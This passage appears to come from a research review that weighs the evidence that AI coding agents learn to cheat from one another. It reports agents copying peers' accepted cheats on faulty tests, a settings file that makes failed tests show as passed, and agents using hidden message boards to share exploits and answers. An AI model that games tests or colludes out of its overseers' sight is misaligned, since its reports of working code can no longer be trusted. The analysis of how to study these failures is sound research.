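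| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| One | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Three | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). That would raise a 7% cheating rate to about 90%.

One explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. They were much more likely to copy a cheat with this label than one marked as rejected or left unlabelled. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

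But 68% is still a lot of copying, so agents probably also learn *how* to cheat from the record. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one (34%) cheated. Lone agents cheated more after seeing a working cheat with no author (12 of 60, up from 4 of 60), and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling agents that the team had accepted a cheat, without showing them the code.

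Warnings worked best before a cheat was recorded as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one recorded as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning and 2 when there were two.

The cheating carried over to new problems, but only within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

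Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the record did not label any code as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise. However, a third of the agents worked on a different problem, and none of those 3,055 agents cheated. The abstract omits this result, which shows that the spread depends heavily on the problem.

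The controls are good. In another experiment with empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. The measurement is fairly objective, because a program checked whether code passed the faulty test. Language models that were not told the experimental condition then read every suspected cheat and a tenth of the other submissions.

The study used many agents but a narrow range of models and problems. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 80% of the agents, and OpenAI made five of the six main models. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Most conditions used 14 problems, all from one benchmark, with six agents on each problem. Vaid plans to release the data when a journal publishes the article, so outsiders cannot yet check the analysis.

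Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found copying in a different set-up. They trained small open models to cheat, then gave code from these models to 14 other models as examples for new tasks. After seeing ten examples of a settings file that made failed tests appear as passed, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the examples used a different trick, which ended the tests early, Opus 4.7 cheated in 18.6%.

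In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheating and Claude did not, while Hu's team found the reverse. The experiments used different model versions, cheats and instructions, so these results are consistent with the claim that some models copy cheating, but they rule out a simple ranking of companies.

### Copying outside the laboratory

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case outside a controlled experiment. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated it with METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. One agent's reasoning gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as grounds for continuing.

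Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example might then have given them a justification for something they would have done anyway. Many agents can also make the same choice without copying each other. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name.

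If agents cheat using the same method, that is better evidence of copying than if they only cheat at the same time. The records show agents using exploits that others had posted. This establishes that cheating methods passed between agents, but not how many of those agents would have cheated on their own initiative.

The investigation's findings may also share a source of error, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

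collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a separate case that outsiders can check. Its investigators found about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were sharing answers to a timed research task. The posts are public, but the agents' reasoning is not, so readers cannot see why they joined in.

Both cases come from one company's internal tasks. They support the laboratory finding that agents learn to cheat from each other, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The table lists the grades for all three patterns.

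| Criterion | Chatbots side with users more than people do | Agents act against instructions | Agents copy cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same construct | Mostly | Partly: some cases may be misunderstandings | Yes in the experiments |
| 2. Direction and size | Direction only | No: rates range from 0% to 95% | Direction only, in models that copy |
| 3. Survives changes | Yes across models, but the product matters | Yes across some wordings, no across models | Partly: some models and problems show none |
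| 4. Controls | Partly: needs more cases where the user is right | Yes in some experiments | Yes |
| 5. No shared fault | Doubtful: same forum, overlapping teams | Mostly: logs, reports and tests differ | Yes in the experiments, doubtful in the field |
| 6. Predicted in advance | Only for giving in to persistent users | Yes in Vaid's experiments | Yes |
| 7. Varies with cause | Partly: users' openness to disagreement matters | Yes for some models | Yes |
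| 8. Reproduced without a stake | Partly: the academic teams overlap | Yes | Partly: nobody has repeated Vaid's experiments |
| **Has it happened?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Is it a general tendency?** | Probably, but its size is uncertain | No, it depends on the model and task | No, but it is strong in some models |
| **How common is it in real use?** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Judgement, artefacts and single models

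A table like this can make judgements look like measurements. Someone had to decide that overlapping teams were "doubtful" and not a clear failure, and another reader could reasonably disagree. Two people should therefore grade a pattern separately, give a reason for each grade and publish their disagreements. Adding up the grades would be more misleading still, because very different evidence can produce the same total. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* gives the example of two claims with equal scores, one supported by excellent experiments on a single model and the other by moderate evidence from two model families.

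A finding produced by a single fault can also pass most of the tests. If a grader scores warmth as flattery, the false result can persist across new prompts, grow as researchers make the model warmer, and match a prediction recorded in advance. An independent team that uses the same grader will then reproduce it. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) found a related problem in ten interpretability papers. The papers used good scores on various checks to support causal claims, but none had a section stating the assumptions that would justify this. Researchers can expose a shared fault by including cases with known answers, but not by adding more checks of the same kind.

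A finding that fails criterion 3 because it is true of only one model may still matter a great deal to the people who use that model. If GPT-5.6 Luna were the only model that copied cheats, a company running thousands of Luna agents would still need to know. The verdict should name the model instead of referring to "AI agents", and can then depend on whether the effect holds across new wordings, graders and tasks within that model.

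### When a verdict should expire

A verified case never expires, because later improvements do not change what happened. A causal finding about a downloadable model can also last as long as someone keeps the same version. Most other verdicts need a date, a model version and a list of events that would require a new test:

- The developer releases a new version or changes the product's instructions, tools or memory.
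- The published test enters a model's training data, or the developer trains the model to pass it.
- People start using the model for different tasks.
- Someone discovers a fault in a grader or dataset that several of the sources used.

A finding about one version of a model should not be extended to a newer version until someone has repeated the test on it. In Hu's experiments with the settings file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of submissions after seeing ten examples, while the newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17.4%.
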